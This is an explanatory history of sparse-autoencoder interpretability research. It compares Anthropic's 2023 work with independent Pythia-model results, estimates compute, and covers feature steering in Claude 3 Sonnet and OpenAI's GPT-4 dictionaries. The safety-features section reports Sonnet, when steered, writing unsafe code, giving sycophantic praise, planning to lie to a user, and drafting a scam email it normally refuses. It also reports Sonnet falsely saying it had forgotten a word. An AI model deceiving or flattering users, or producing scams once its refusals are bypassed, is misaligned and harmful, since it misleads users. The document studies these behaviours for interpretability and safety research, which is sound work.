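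Bricken and colleagues also relied on the Pythia results to argue that the method might scale to the largest models. Their own paper covered only one-layer models, so it couldn't show that the method works on deeper ones. They cited the Pythia paper as evidence that it works on somewhat larger models, and added that their own preliminary results pointed the same way.

Cunningham and colleagues cite four earlier papers from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, including *Toy Models of Superposition*. They adopt that paper's long-term aim of listing all of a model's features to show that it will not behave dangerously. They don't cite the May notes, so their readers wouldn't learn that Anthropic was working on the same approach. But those notes reported no features from a language model, so there were no comparable results to cite.

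One reviewer later got the order wrong, describing the Conjecture report as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey replied that, given the dates, neither the report nor the Pythia paper could reasonably be called a reproduction, and the reviewer corrected the comment. Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for a related pattern, in which well-known scientists get more credit than lesser-known ones for similar work. A single mistaken comment is little evidence that this happened here, but it shows that readers can assume the better-known group came first.

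### People who changed sides

Several of those involved later moved between organisations. Sharkey had left Conjecture for Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, by the time the Pythia paper came out. Cunningham later joined Anthropic and co-wrote its May 2024 paper on features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Wes Gurnee, who had given feedback on the Pythia paper, finished his doctorate at MIT before joining Anthropic's interpretability team, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*.

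Cunningham and Gurnee moved to Anthropic too late to affect the independence of the 2023 results. Bricken's move came earlier and mattered more. He commented on the Conjecture report as an outsider and was at Anthropic a month later, bringing an interest in sparse coding with him. He thought that without the chance meeting with Hume he would probably still have applied to Anthropic, but at least a year later.

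### Who was following whom?

On one account, outsiders quickly carried out a plan that Anthropic had published. *Toy Models of Superposition* defined the problem, named dictionary learning as a possible solution and included a small network that becomes the core of a sparse autoencoder when its halves are swapped. The Conjecture team cited this work as its motivation, and the Pythia team then extended Conjecture's experiments.

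Much of this is true, but it overstates Anthropic's role in the choice of method. *Toy Models of Superposition* had left three approaches open. Dictionary learning was decades old, and Yun and colleagues had used it on a transformer in 2021, before Anthropic's paper. The toy models also didn't require access to Claude or any other large model, so the idea depended little on the company's unpublished systems.

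The opposite account is that Anthropic adopted a method outsiders had tested first. Conjecture showed in December 2022 that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features. Five months later, Anthropic was leaning towards the same method but hadn't settled on it. In July 2023, while Anthropic's notes contained nothing on the subject, the Pythia team reported interpretable features in a public language model. Anthropic's paper followed in October and credited Sharkey and his co-authors with the focus on sparse autoencoders.

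The dates support this account, but they don't show that the Pythia posts changed Anthropic's mind. The May notes already included one of the main reasons Bricken and colleagues give for choosing the autoencoder, which is that stronger methods might find features the model itself can't use. Anthropic's team was also building the infrastructure for a large-scale study by then, before the Pythia team had announced any results.

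Merton's question about what would have happened otherwise is a clearer test of independence than the dates. Each team would probably have published much the same paper without the other's work, although Anthropic's would probably have had less evidence that the method worked on deeper models. The Pythia team relied on Conjecture's report, OpenAI's scoring method and open models rather than on Anthropic's autoencoder project.

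It is harder to imagine the two efforts without the Conjecture report, because both teams depended on it. Sharkey estimated that it had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. He was judging his own work, and the range is wide, but such a modest estimate is plausible because Anthropic already had dictionary learning on its list of approaches and Bricken was about to arrive with experience in it. The Pythia team could have been delayed longer without the report, since its project began as a replication of Conjecture's experiments.

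*Toy Models of Superposition* was the only Anthropic contribution that both 2023 teams relied on heavily. Once it was public, researchers inside and outside the company could pursue the same idea, and both teams did so with a method that others had tested first.

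## Did either 2023 result need resources that only a developer had?

Unlike the independent researchers, Anthropic had unpublished models, plenty of computing power and a salaried research team. Its team made little use of those models or that computing power for its 2023 paper. They studied a one-layer transformer that an outsider could have trained in about a day, while the independent researchers studied much larger models.

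### The inputs compared

Most of a small language model's parameters are in its embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. Robert Huben therefore left these tables out when he compared the models' sizes in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. He estimated that Anthropic's model has about 200,000 remaining parameters. Pythia-70M has 19 million, roughly 100 times as many, and Pythia-410M has 300 million, about 1,500 times as many.

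| | Anthropic | Pythia team |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | One-layer transformer made for the study | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both public |
| Parameters outside the embeddings | About 200,000 (Huben's estimate) | 19 million and 300 million |
| Text | The Pile | The Pile, with OpenWebText for scoring |
| Activation vectors per dictionary | About 8.2 billion, without repeats | 5 to 50 million, usually with one to three passes |
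| Compute per dictionary | About 35 minutes for the main one and 18 hours for the largest, on one card (estimated below) | Under an hour on one A40 |
| People | 24 authors, including 5 core contributors | 5 authors |
| Scoring model | Claude 2 | GPT-4 for explanations, GPT-3.5 for predictions |

EleutherAI had assembled the Pile as well as training the Pythia models, so Anthropic's paper also relied on that non-profit's work.

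In Anthropic's paper, Bricken and colleagues used Claude only to describe and score features. They had Claude write out its predicted activations as text, so scoring required only the model's replies. Anthropic was already selling access to Claude 2, so a customer could have run the same test.

### An estimate of the compute

Bricken and colleagues describe their training runs in enough detail for a rough estimate. The main autoencoder has two matrices, each with 512 × 4,096 entries, or about 4.2 million weights in total. Training takes about six operations per weight for each activation vector: a multiplication and an addition to compute the output, and about twice as many to work out how to change the weights. For the 8.2 billion training vectors, the total is

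2 × 512 × 4,096 weights × 6 operations × 8.2 billion vectors ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for a good data-centre graphics card in 2023, this takes about 35 minutes. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features and takes about 18 hours.

By the same method, training the language model took more compute than training the main dictionary. Based on Huben's figures, each token passes through about 200,000 ordinary weights and another 6.4 million in the output table. At six operations per weight, training on 100 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 11 hours on the same card. The team trained two such models. Running the finished model to collect activations added little compute because the model is small.

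Anthropic published 90 dictionaries. If all of them had been as large as the largest, training them all would have taken about 69 days on one card and cost about $3,300 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Most were smaller, so these runs probably cost less, unless the card ran well below the assumed speed.

This estimate leaves out the team's unpublished experiments. Bricken and Adly Templeton repeatedly changed the algorithm and its settings, and their co-authors write that it is hard to convey how much work this took. The estimate also leaves out the sparse models and older dictionary-learning methods that the team tried first. But even if all this took ten times as much compute as the 90 dictionaries, the compute would still cost less than an engineer's annual salary.

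Staff time was the expensive part of Anthropic's work. Besides the researchers who analysed features, its paper's authors include people who built tools for training very small models, scaled up the data processing, created the interface for browsing features and set up the automatic scoring. The team could also ask the rest of the company for help, and colleagues joined a "Feature Party" to explore what the autoencoders had found. An outside group could have hired people to do all this, but the Pythia paper's five authors had no such staff.

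### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda tested how easily one person outside Anthropic could reproduce its work. His *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) describes an autoencoder for the MLP layer of gelu-1l, an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. Another post linked to it on 5 December 2023, so it appeared within about two months of Anthropic's paper.

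His autoencoder had 16,384 features, or eight per neuron, the same ratio as in Anthropic's main dictionary. He trained it on activations from 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on a single A6000 workstation graphics card.

Nanda's run also provides a check on the estimate above. By the same formula, it took about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, four times as many as Anthropic's main dictionary. Over 12 hours, that is about 1.9 × 10¹³ per second, less than a fifth of the assumed rate. The formula counts only the autoencoder's arithmetic, but the 12 hours also included running the language model and moving data. At that speed, Anthropic's main dictionary would take about three hours and its largest about four days, both still within a single researcher's means.

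The autoencoder recovered 92% of the loss. Nanda also reports that replacing every activation with the average activation recovers 25%. Measured from that baseline, the autoencoder recovered (92 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 89%.

Six of the first eight features he read, excluding the rarest ones, seemed interpretable. One fired on headlines in title case, and another fired on phrases such as "and I" and made "'ll" more likely to come next. Eight features are too few for a reliable percentage, and he didn't score them blind, but the result agrees with Anthropic's much larger sample.

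About 60% of Nanda's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these were hard to interpret. The remaining 40% come to roughly 6,500 features, about three per neuron. Anthropic had found about seven per neuron, but with a much looser cutoff of one token in a million, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Nanda still found more features than the MLP layer had neurons, which the Pythia team had struggled to do.

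He got this far despite several problems, so the basic result evidently doesn't depend on getting every detail right. In his first attempts, he set the sparsity penalty too high and nearly every feature died. He restarted rare features with new random weights instead of following Anthropic's more elaborate procedure. A bug let the lengths of the feature directions drift. He didn't have the disk space to store 2 billion activation vectors, which would have filled about 8 terabytes at two bytes per number, so he kept a smaller pool of shuffled activations and refilled it as he went.

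Nanda, however, was an experienced interpretability researcher who had discussed the preliminary results with Anthropic. Its researchers also gave him advice, for example to avoid putting many tokens from the same passage into one training batch. His replication is good evidence about cost, but weaker evidence about how someone without these contacts would have fared.

It also produced findings that were useful to Anthropic. Nanda noticed that his rare features had nearly identical encoder weights but different decoder directions. An autoencoder trained from another random starting point learned almost the same shared encoder direction. When he barred the autoencoder from using that direction, the rare features clustered around a new one. A reader suggested that these features were slowly dying because the penalty pushes useless features to fire as rarely as possible, and that many such features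 may end up with the same solution.

Templeton and two colleagues cited Nanda's observation in a research note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site. Rare features took up most of the capacity of Anthropic's very wide autoencoders, which made it harder to find more features. Nanda had helped diagnose this problem using one graphics card and an open model.

He also proposed saving compute by training the autoencoder on what the layer writes to the residual stream. The 2,048 neurons of gelu-1l write into a residual stream with 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activations can't affect the output. The autoencoder would be a quarter of the size. Anthropic's model has the same ratio of neurons to residual stream dimensions.

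### What the independent researchers drew on

The Pythia team had institutional support but no access to a developer's unpublished models. The input that had taken the most compute was the Pythia models themselves. EleutherAI trained each of them on 300 billion tokens, which by the same formula took about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations for Pythia-70M and 6 × 10²⁰ for Pythia-410M. On the card assumed above, that training would take 9 days and 73 days, compared with 11 hours for one of Anthropic's small models. EleutherAI had published the weights, so the team could use the trained models for free.

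The acknowledgments of Cunningham and colleagues list the other support:

- CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, provided computing power through EleutherAI.
- OpenAI gave credits for its models through its Researcher Access Program.
- The Long Term Future Fund supported Logan Riggs Smith, and an Open Philanthropy grant supported Robert Huben. Both funders make grants for AI safety research.
- The MATS training programme, with funding from the charity AI Safety Support, helped Hoagy Cunningham.

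The team had begun with less. It trained its first language model in about nine hours on four RTX 3090 gaming cards, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*. It had also written its own code because Conjecture's was proprietary, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*.

OpenAI's credits were the only resource from a developer of frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. They paid for the automatic scores that the comparison with other methods relied on. The team didn't need OpenAI's models to train autoencoders, remove features or trace the circuit for closing parentheses.

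The credits were probably worth little. Bricken and colleagues estimated that using a model such as GPT-4 to simulate 100,000 features over 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000. The Pythia team's main comparison covered 150 directions for each of five methods in each of six layers, or 4,500 in total, with 640 tokens for each. At the same price per token, that would cost about $90 to $180. Each prompt also contains instructions and worked examples, so the real cost could have been many times higher, but an ordinary research grant could have covered it.

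Anthropic also shared some of its engineering knowledge in its paper's appendix of advice on training autoencoders. In February 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* credited advice from Anthropic and others with making training faster. That project also came out of MATS, with funding from the Manifund regranting programme and Lightspeed Grants.

### Why did Anthropic do better on an MLP layer?

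Anthropic didn't use a production model, so access to one can't explain why it found so many more features per neuron than the Pythia team did. The teams differed in how much data they used, how they trained their autoencoders and which layers they studied.

Anthropic used at least 160 times as many activation vectors per dictionary as the independent researchers did. This matters most for rare features. A feature that fires on one token in a million fires about 50 times in 50 million vectors, but about 8,200 times in 8.2 billion. Bricken and colleagues used so much data partly to find such features, and they kept finding rarer ones as they trained larger dictionaries.

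The Pythia team could have trained at least a few dictionaries on that much data. At the pace of its own runs, 8.2 billion vectors would have taken at most a week on one A40. Training dozens of dictionaries to find good settings would have required more GPUs or more time, and the team could not have known in advance that it would be worthwhile.

More data may also have kept features alive. In Anthropic's experiments, the number of dead features depended on several training choices, including whether the autoencoder saw the same data repeatedly. The Pythia team made as many as ten passes over its data for the dictionaries in its main comparison. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because most features in the Pythia team's residual-stream autoencoders stayed alive. Anthropic also used separate encoder and decoder weights and restarted dead features, which probably helped.

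Anthropic also chose an easier model to study. Bricken and colleagues picked a one-layer model partly because they expected it to contain fewer ground-truth features, which smaller dictionaries might cover with less compute. The Pythia team's MLP dictionaries kept many of their features in the early layers but lost them in later ones. Anthropic avoided that problem because its model had only one layer.

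Nanda's replication doesn't show how much each difference mattered, since he too used a one-layer model and far more data than the Pythia team. A follow-up comment on his post describes autoencoders for a two-layer model with the same settings. They had some dead features but few that almost never fired, and one of them, apparently for the final layer, had no dead features. This is weak evidence that the method's success on MLP layers wasn't limited to one-layer models. The method had also changed, however, because these autoencoders were trained on what the MLP layer writes to the residual stream.

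### The argument for frontier models

Seven months before its paper on features, Anthropic had published its reasons for working with the largest models. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company describes the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for its existence. It accepts that researchers could in principle do useful experiments on smaller models alone, but doesn't think this is enough in practice. It argues that large models differ in kind from small ones, and gives four more specific reasons:

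- Many of the most serious dangers may arise only in systems close to human level.
- Many safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods, and the models' own properties, change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

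The 2023 results show that sparse autoencoders can work on small models. Even Anthropic developed its version on a model that was tiny by the standards of the time. The results are a counterexample to the view that all important safety methods must come from work on frontier models, but Anthropic hadn't claimed that. It has cited progress on small language models as a reason to think that mechanistic interpretability might succeed.

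The claim about methods fits automatic scoring better, because scoring requires a model that can write a sensible explanation and apply it to new text. Both teams used a large model this way to study a smaller one, but they needed only ordinary customer access to the large model.

Neither team reported much about how the method changes with scale. The Pythia team ran its main scoring comparison on one size of model and its main patching experiment on another, so its results don't show a trend across sizes. Bricken and colleagues called scaling to frontier models one of the most important open questions. Neither team could test the claims about danger, such as whether features would reveal a plan to deceive someone, because their models were too weak to carry out such a plan.

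Anthropic also acknowledges that its strategy of doing safety research on large models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Work on small models carries much less of this risk. The 2023 results therefore give both developers and outsiders a reason to test new interpretability methods on small models first.

Bricken and colleagues give a different reason to expect developers to have an advantage. They predict that much of mechanistic interpretability will depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", an area in which frontier companies have expertise. This reason would hold even if every developer published its weights, because studying a larger model takes more staff and computing power.

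## How were features found in Claude 3 Sonnet and other production models?

When Anthropic's team published its one-layer results in October 2023, it had already worked out roughly what a large model would require. Bricken and colleagues took as an example a single MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary with 100 features per neuron. That makes a million features, and each needs 10,000 weights in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder:

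2 × 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 20 billion weights

A transformer with MLP layers this wide typically has only a few billion parameters, so the autoencoder for one layer would be larger than the whole model. Many features would also be rare, so the autoencoder might need a substantial fraction of the text the model had learned from. The team thought training it could cost more than training the original model. They were still optimistic because they saw the remaining problem as engineering, where frontier companies have "significant expertise".

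Less than eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues described features from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's middle-sized production model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They studied the version that customers were using at the time.

### Three dictionaries

Anthropic's team trained its autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. In 2023 the Pythia team, rather than Anthropic's, had concentrated on the residual stream. Hoagy Cunningham, a member of the Pythia team who had since joined Anthropic, ran the tests that showed it was a workable choice for Sonnet.

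Templeton and colleagues give three reasons for the choice:

- The residual stream holds fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so the autoencoder is smaller and cheaper to train.
- They suspected that large models often spread one feature over several layers. The residual stream gathers the parts of such a feature from all earlier layers, though not from later ones.
- They expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features.

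They used Anthropic's training recipe of April 2024 and made dictionaries of three sizes:

| Features | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many live ones. Some of the dead features may be rare, since the team counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not firing in such a sample.

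Anthropic doesn't disclose Sonnet's size, so outsiders can't calculate how many weights the dictionaries have. The largest has about 67 billion weights for every 1,000 numbers in Sonnet's residual stream. Its total therefore exceeds the 20 billion in the 2023 example unless the residual stream holds fewer than 300 numbers, and even Pythia-70M's holds 512.

In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average activation would explain 0%. The features therefore missed up to 35% of the variance. The team doesn't report how well Sonnet predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, so how much this gap affects its predictions is unknown.

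The paper's list of contributions supports the forecast about engineering. Adly Templeton split the autoencoder across several accelerator cards. Others built tools to shuffle a much larger set of activations, manage many interdependent computing jobs, and display millions of features.

### Scaling laws for autoencoders

Tuning the largest dictionary by trial and error would have taken a great deal of compute, so the team used scaling laws, which are formulas fit to small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a fixed amount of compute allows either more features or longer training. The team trained many autoencoders with different combinations of the two and found which had the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

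The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The best number of features and the best number of steps also followed power laws. With ten times the compute, it was best to use slightly more than 3.2 times as many features and slightly less than 3.2 times as many steps. If the two had grown equally fast, each would have increased by a factor of about 3.2. The team used these trends to decide how long to train the largest dictionary and how large each adjustment of its weights should be.

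The loss is only a stand-in for interpretability, and it depends on the weight of the sparsity penalty, which Templeton and colleagues set to 5. They found that dictionaries with a low loss at this setting tended to have interpretable features, but they had little confidence that it was the best setting. They named the lack of a direct measure of success as one of the main limitations of their work.

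### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The paper's best-known feature, number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2023 the team had tested its Arabic-script feature with a formula for how likely a string was to be Arabic. No such formula exists for a bridge, so the researchers had Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, grade about 1,000 passages on which the feature fired:

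- **0:** the feature's description has nothing to do with the passage
- **1:** the description is only vaguely related to the passage, or relates to a part far from the activating words
- **2:** the description loosely fits the activating words, or fits the text near them
- **3:** the description cleanly identifies the activating words

Passages with strong activations matched the description very well. Weaker activations also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. A feature's strength may represent how confident the model is or how central the concept is, but the autoencoder may also have separated related concepts imperfectly.

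These grades show that the bridge is usually the topic when the feature fires strongly. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to test the converse, that the feature fires whenever the bridge is the topic, because it is difficult to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

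The feature also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text. When they gave Sonnet one such photograph, the bridge feature ranked first among the features that didn't also fire on a picture of Taylor Swift. This is good evidence that Sonnet represents the bridge similarly in text and in images. But the researchers chose the images by hand, so we can't tell how reliably the feature responds to pictures.

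Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge with more than one feature. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest features after the one for the bridge itself stood for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. Features also split as the dictionaries grew. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven.

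The team had picked this feature because it was easy to interpret, so it is weak evidence about the rest. For a fairer comparison, they applied the automatic scoring method from 2023 to 100 random features and 100 random neurons. The features scored clearly higher on average. The features also weren't copies of neurons. For 82% of a random sample from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

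### Steering Sonnet

To steer Sonnet, the team held a feature at a chosen strength on every token. As in the Pythia team's patching experiment, they left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic let the public try this within days of the paper. The demonstration was online for 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. Simon Willison (2024) writes in *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

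The team could steer Sonnet in both directions with a feature for errors in code. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. When the team set it to three times its maximum, Sonnet invented an error message for a correct program. When they set it to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet gave the output a faulty program would have produced without the fault. After a small change to the prompt, it also rewrote the program correctly.

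Most of these effects required stronger activations than the feature ever reaches without steering. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because several related features are normally active together, while steering changes only one. At about 100 times the maximum, the output typically turned into nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Steering therefore shows what a feature's direction does beyond its normal range, which may differ from what the feature does in ordinary text.

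Removing features avoids this problem, because no feature has to exceed its normal range. The researchers gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then removed each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. The five features with the largest effect stood for concepts a person would use to work out the answer: Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, Bryant's team.

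Anyone who looked only at the most active features would have missed most of the important ones. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. Across this example and a simpler one, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was only 0.12. As a check, the researchers asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still mattered most, while those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". For some other prompts, the important features mostly described the input or the output and revealed no intermediate steps.

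### Features related to safety

The researchers also looked for features that might matter for safety. They usually gave Sonnet a prompt about a topic, noted which features fired and discarded those that also fired on unrelated prompts. They found features for deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and many other topics. Steering with several of them changed Sonnet's behaviour in the expected way:

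| Feature | Strength, relative to its maximum | Sonnet's output |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 times | A program that reserves one byte too little memory for a text and never releases the memory |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times | Extravagant praise for a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 times | A plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
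| Scam emails | 10 times | An email asking for $1,000,000, where it normally refuses to write one |

In another test, the team asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet said it had, although a transformer can't forget a word on request. Just before it answered, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the team set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget information. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also led to a truthful answer. The test used a single prompt, so it doesn't show that either feature could detect or prevent lies in general.

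Templeton and colleagues repeatedly warn against reading too much into such features. A feature that represents lying doesn't show that the model can lie, let alone that it does. The text that models learn from is full of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so the team wasn't surprised that Sonnet represents these things. They write that many features seem plausibly useful for safety, but that their work doesn't show any to be useful in practice.

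Anthropic's researchers thought it more informative to ask when such features fire, but even this can mislead. When they asked Sonnet about itself, some of the most active features represented ghosts, robots and AI that threatens humanity. This doesn't mean Sonnet has hostile goals, because a model may use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

Researchers can also find a direction for steering without a dictionary, by taking the average activation on a few examples of a concept and subtracting the average on a few counterexamples. The team tried this simpler method on seven concepts for which steering with features had worked. It worked about as well for two of them and had no useful effect for the other five. The comparison favoured features, because the simpler method had only one or two examples of each kind. With more examples, it might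 do as well or better. The dictionary has a clearer advantage in revealing concepts that nobody thought to look for, as it did with the internal-conflict feature in the forgetting test.

### How many concepts were missing?

Sonnet can list all of London's boroughs when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To check whether a concept had a feature, they gave Sonnet the concept's name, took the five features that fired most on the last token, and had Sonnet write a description of each. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

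The team used the same procedure for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how common it was in the training text. A concept always had a 50% chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

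Training compute would grow much faster than the dictionary. If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it would grow with the square of the number of features. A billion live features is about 83 times as many as the team had, so training would take roughly 7,000 times the compute.

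A reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, because several broader features together can identify it. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. Even so, they thought their dictionaries were probably too small by orders of magnitude, though they had no estimate of the total number of features. They expected that finding all of them, in every layer, would take far more compute than training Sonnet and would therefore require much more efficient methods. The worry of 2023 was justified for a complete list of features, but a useful partial list was feasible.

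### OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4

In June 2024, Leo Gao and eight colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which they applied the method to GPT-4. They trained their largest dictionary, which has 16 million features, on activations from 40 billion tokens. They took these activations from a point five sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many features that weren't yet specialised for predicting the next token.

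OpenAI's researchers used TopK, which keeps only the k strongest features for each activation. If the encoder computes strengths of 2.0, 0.3, 1.1 and 0.2 for four features, a ReLU keeps all four, while TopK with k = 2 keeps only 2.0 and 1.1. With an L1 penalty, researchers have to try different penalty weights until they get the sparsity they want, but with TopK they set it directly through k. The idea comes from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. In OpenAI's tests, TopK reconstructed activations better than the standard ReLU design at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

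OpenAI also reduced the number of dead features. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died in its experiments. The researchers made two changes:

1. At the start of training, they set each feature's encoder weights to match its decoder direction.
2. During training, they added a second loss term. It takes the error left by the live features and measures how well the strongest of the dead features can reconstruct it. This gives dead features a gradient, so they can learn something useful and start firing again.

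Only 7% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead by Anthropic's definition. That left about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size.

### How well did the GPT-4 autoencoders scale?

Like Anthropic, OpenAI's researchers found that the reconstruction error fell as a power law when they made the best use of each compute budget. They doubted that this was a sound way to compare dictionaries, because researchers want an autoencoder for its features rather than its reconstructions, and a larger dictionary can reach a lower error more easily because it has more features to choose from. They also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving, which shows the best reconstruction their method can reach at each size. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65, so ten times as many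 features needed about 4.5 times as much data. Anthropic assumed that data must grow in proportion to features, which would mean ten times as much. But OpenAI's researchers note that their trend can't continue forever, because each feature would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

They also fitted a formula for how the error depends on both the number of features, n, and the number active at once, k. With k = 32 it comes to approximately

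error = 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

Guessing the average activation for every token would give an error of 1. The formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million features and about 0.30 for 16 million. Halving the second term takes about 70 times as many features, and no number of features brings the error below 0.20. The researchers suggest that the activations may contain noise or other structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture. Allowing more active features lowers this minimum error. Larger language models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

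The researchers also tested how well GPT-4 predicted text when the largest dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activation. The dictionary scored 98.2% on the usual "loss recovered" measure, but, as with Anthropic's one-layer model, this measure makes a reconstruction look better than it is. The researchers therefore also estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its compute.

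To evaluate individual features, researchers at OpenAI collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the sentiment or language of a text, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each answer. In GPT-4, the best features predicted the answers better than individual coordinates of the residual stream did. The features' predictions also improved as the autoencoder trained, although its training didn't use the task labels. The test takes little compute, but it covers only concepts that researchers already expect a model to have.

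### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published an online display of the features with text that activates them. The examples come from the Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections, so Anthropic could show them without revealing its own training data. Readers could use the examples to judge whether a feature's label fitted. Customers could also confirm how Sonnet behaved without steering, for example by checking that it could name all the boroughs.

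Nobody outside Anthropic could measure a feature's activation on new text, repeat the scoring or remove a feature. The public demonstration was an exception, but it offered only one feature for one day. Templeton and colleagues also left out the size of the model and the units on some plots, for safety and competitive reasons. Readers could learn that the loss followed a power law, but not how much compute was used to train the dictionaries.

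OpenAI released more that outsiders could run, including its training code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an open model. Those autoencoders were the only trained dictionaries from either project that outsiders could download. OpenAI also published a viewer for them and for the 16-million-feature GPT-4 dictionary. Outsiders could test whether TopK reconstructs activations better and leaves few features dead, and other researchers soon trained dictionaries on larger open models. But outsiders couldn't check the results for GPT-4 itself, including the 10% figure, because that would require GPT-4's activations and a record of how its loss had fallen with training compute.

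## How far has the method been taken on open models since 2023?

Outsiders couldn't rerun the work on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, but they could apply the same method to any model with open weights. By 2026 such models had up to 2.8 trillion parameters. By then researchers had also replaced the autoencoder's L1 penalty and its rule for choosing the active features. One variant of the autoencoder reconstructs a layer's computation instead of an activation.

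### Separating detection from strength

The encoder of a 2023 autoencoder decides which features are active and also estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty is useful for the first job but distorts the second, because it makes every strength slightly too small. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the encoder a separate calculation for each job. In their Gated autoencoder, the strength of feature i is

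fᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Both g and m are weighted sums of the activation's entries plus a bias. The gate g determines whether the feature is active, and m sets its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to g, so it no longer reduces the strengths. To avoid doubling the size of the encoder, the team used the same direction for both sums and let only the scale and the bias differ, which adds two numbers per feature.

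The gate is either on or off, so it provides no gradient for training. The team therefore applied the L1 penalty to the positive values of g and added a loss term that trains those values alone to reconstruct the activation. Each training step takes about 50% more compute as a result, so for a fair comparison they gave the ordinary autoencoder 50% more features. The Gated autoencoder still needed only about half as many active features to reconstruct activations about as well. They tested it on gelu-1l (the model from Neel Nanda's replication), Pythia-2.8B and Google's open-weight Gemma-7B.

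Rescaling an ordinary autoencoder's strengths after training didn't work as well. The L1 penalty also affects which directions the autoencoder learns, and rescaling can't correct those.

Because the two sums share a direction, a Gated encoder is equivalent to a single sum z with a threshold θ. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), from largely the same team, uses this simpler form, called JumpReLU:

f = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

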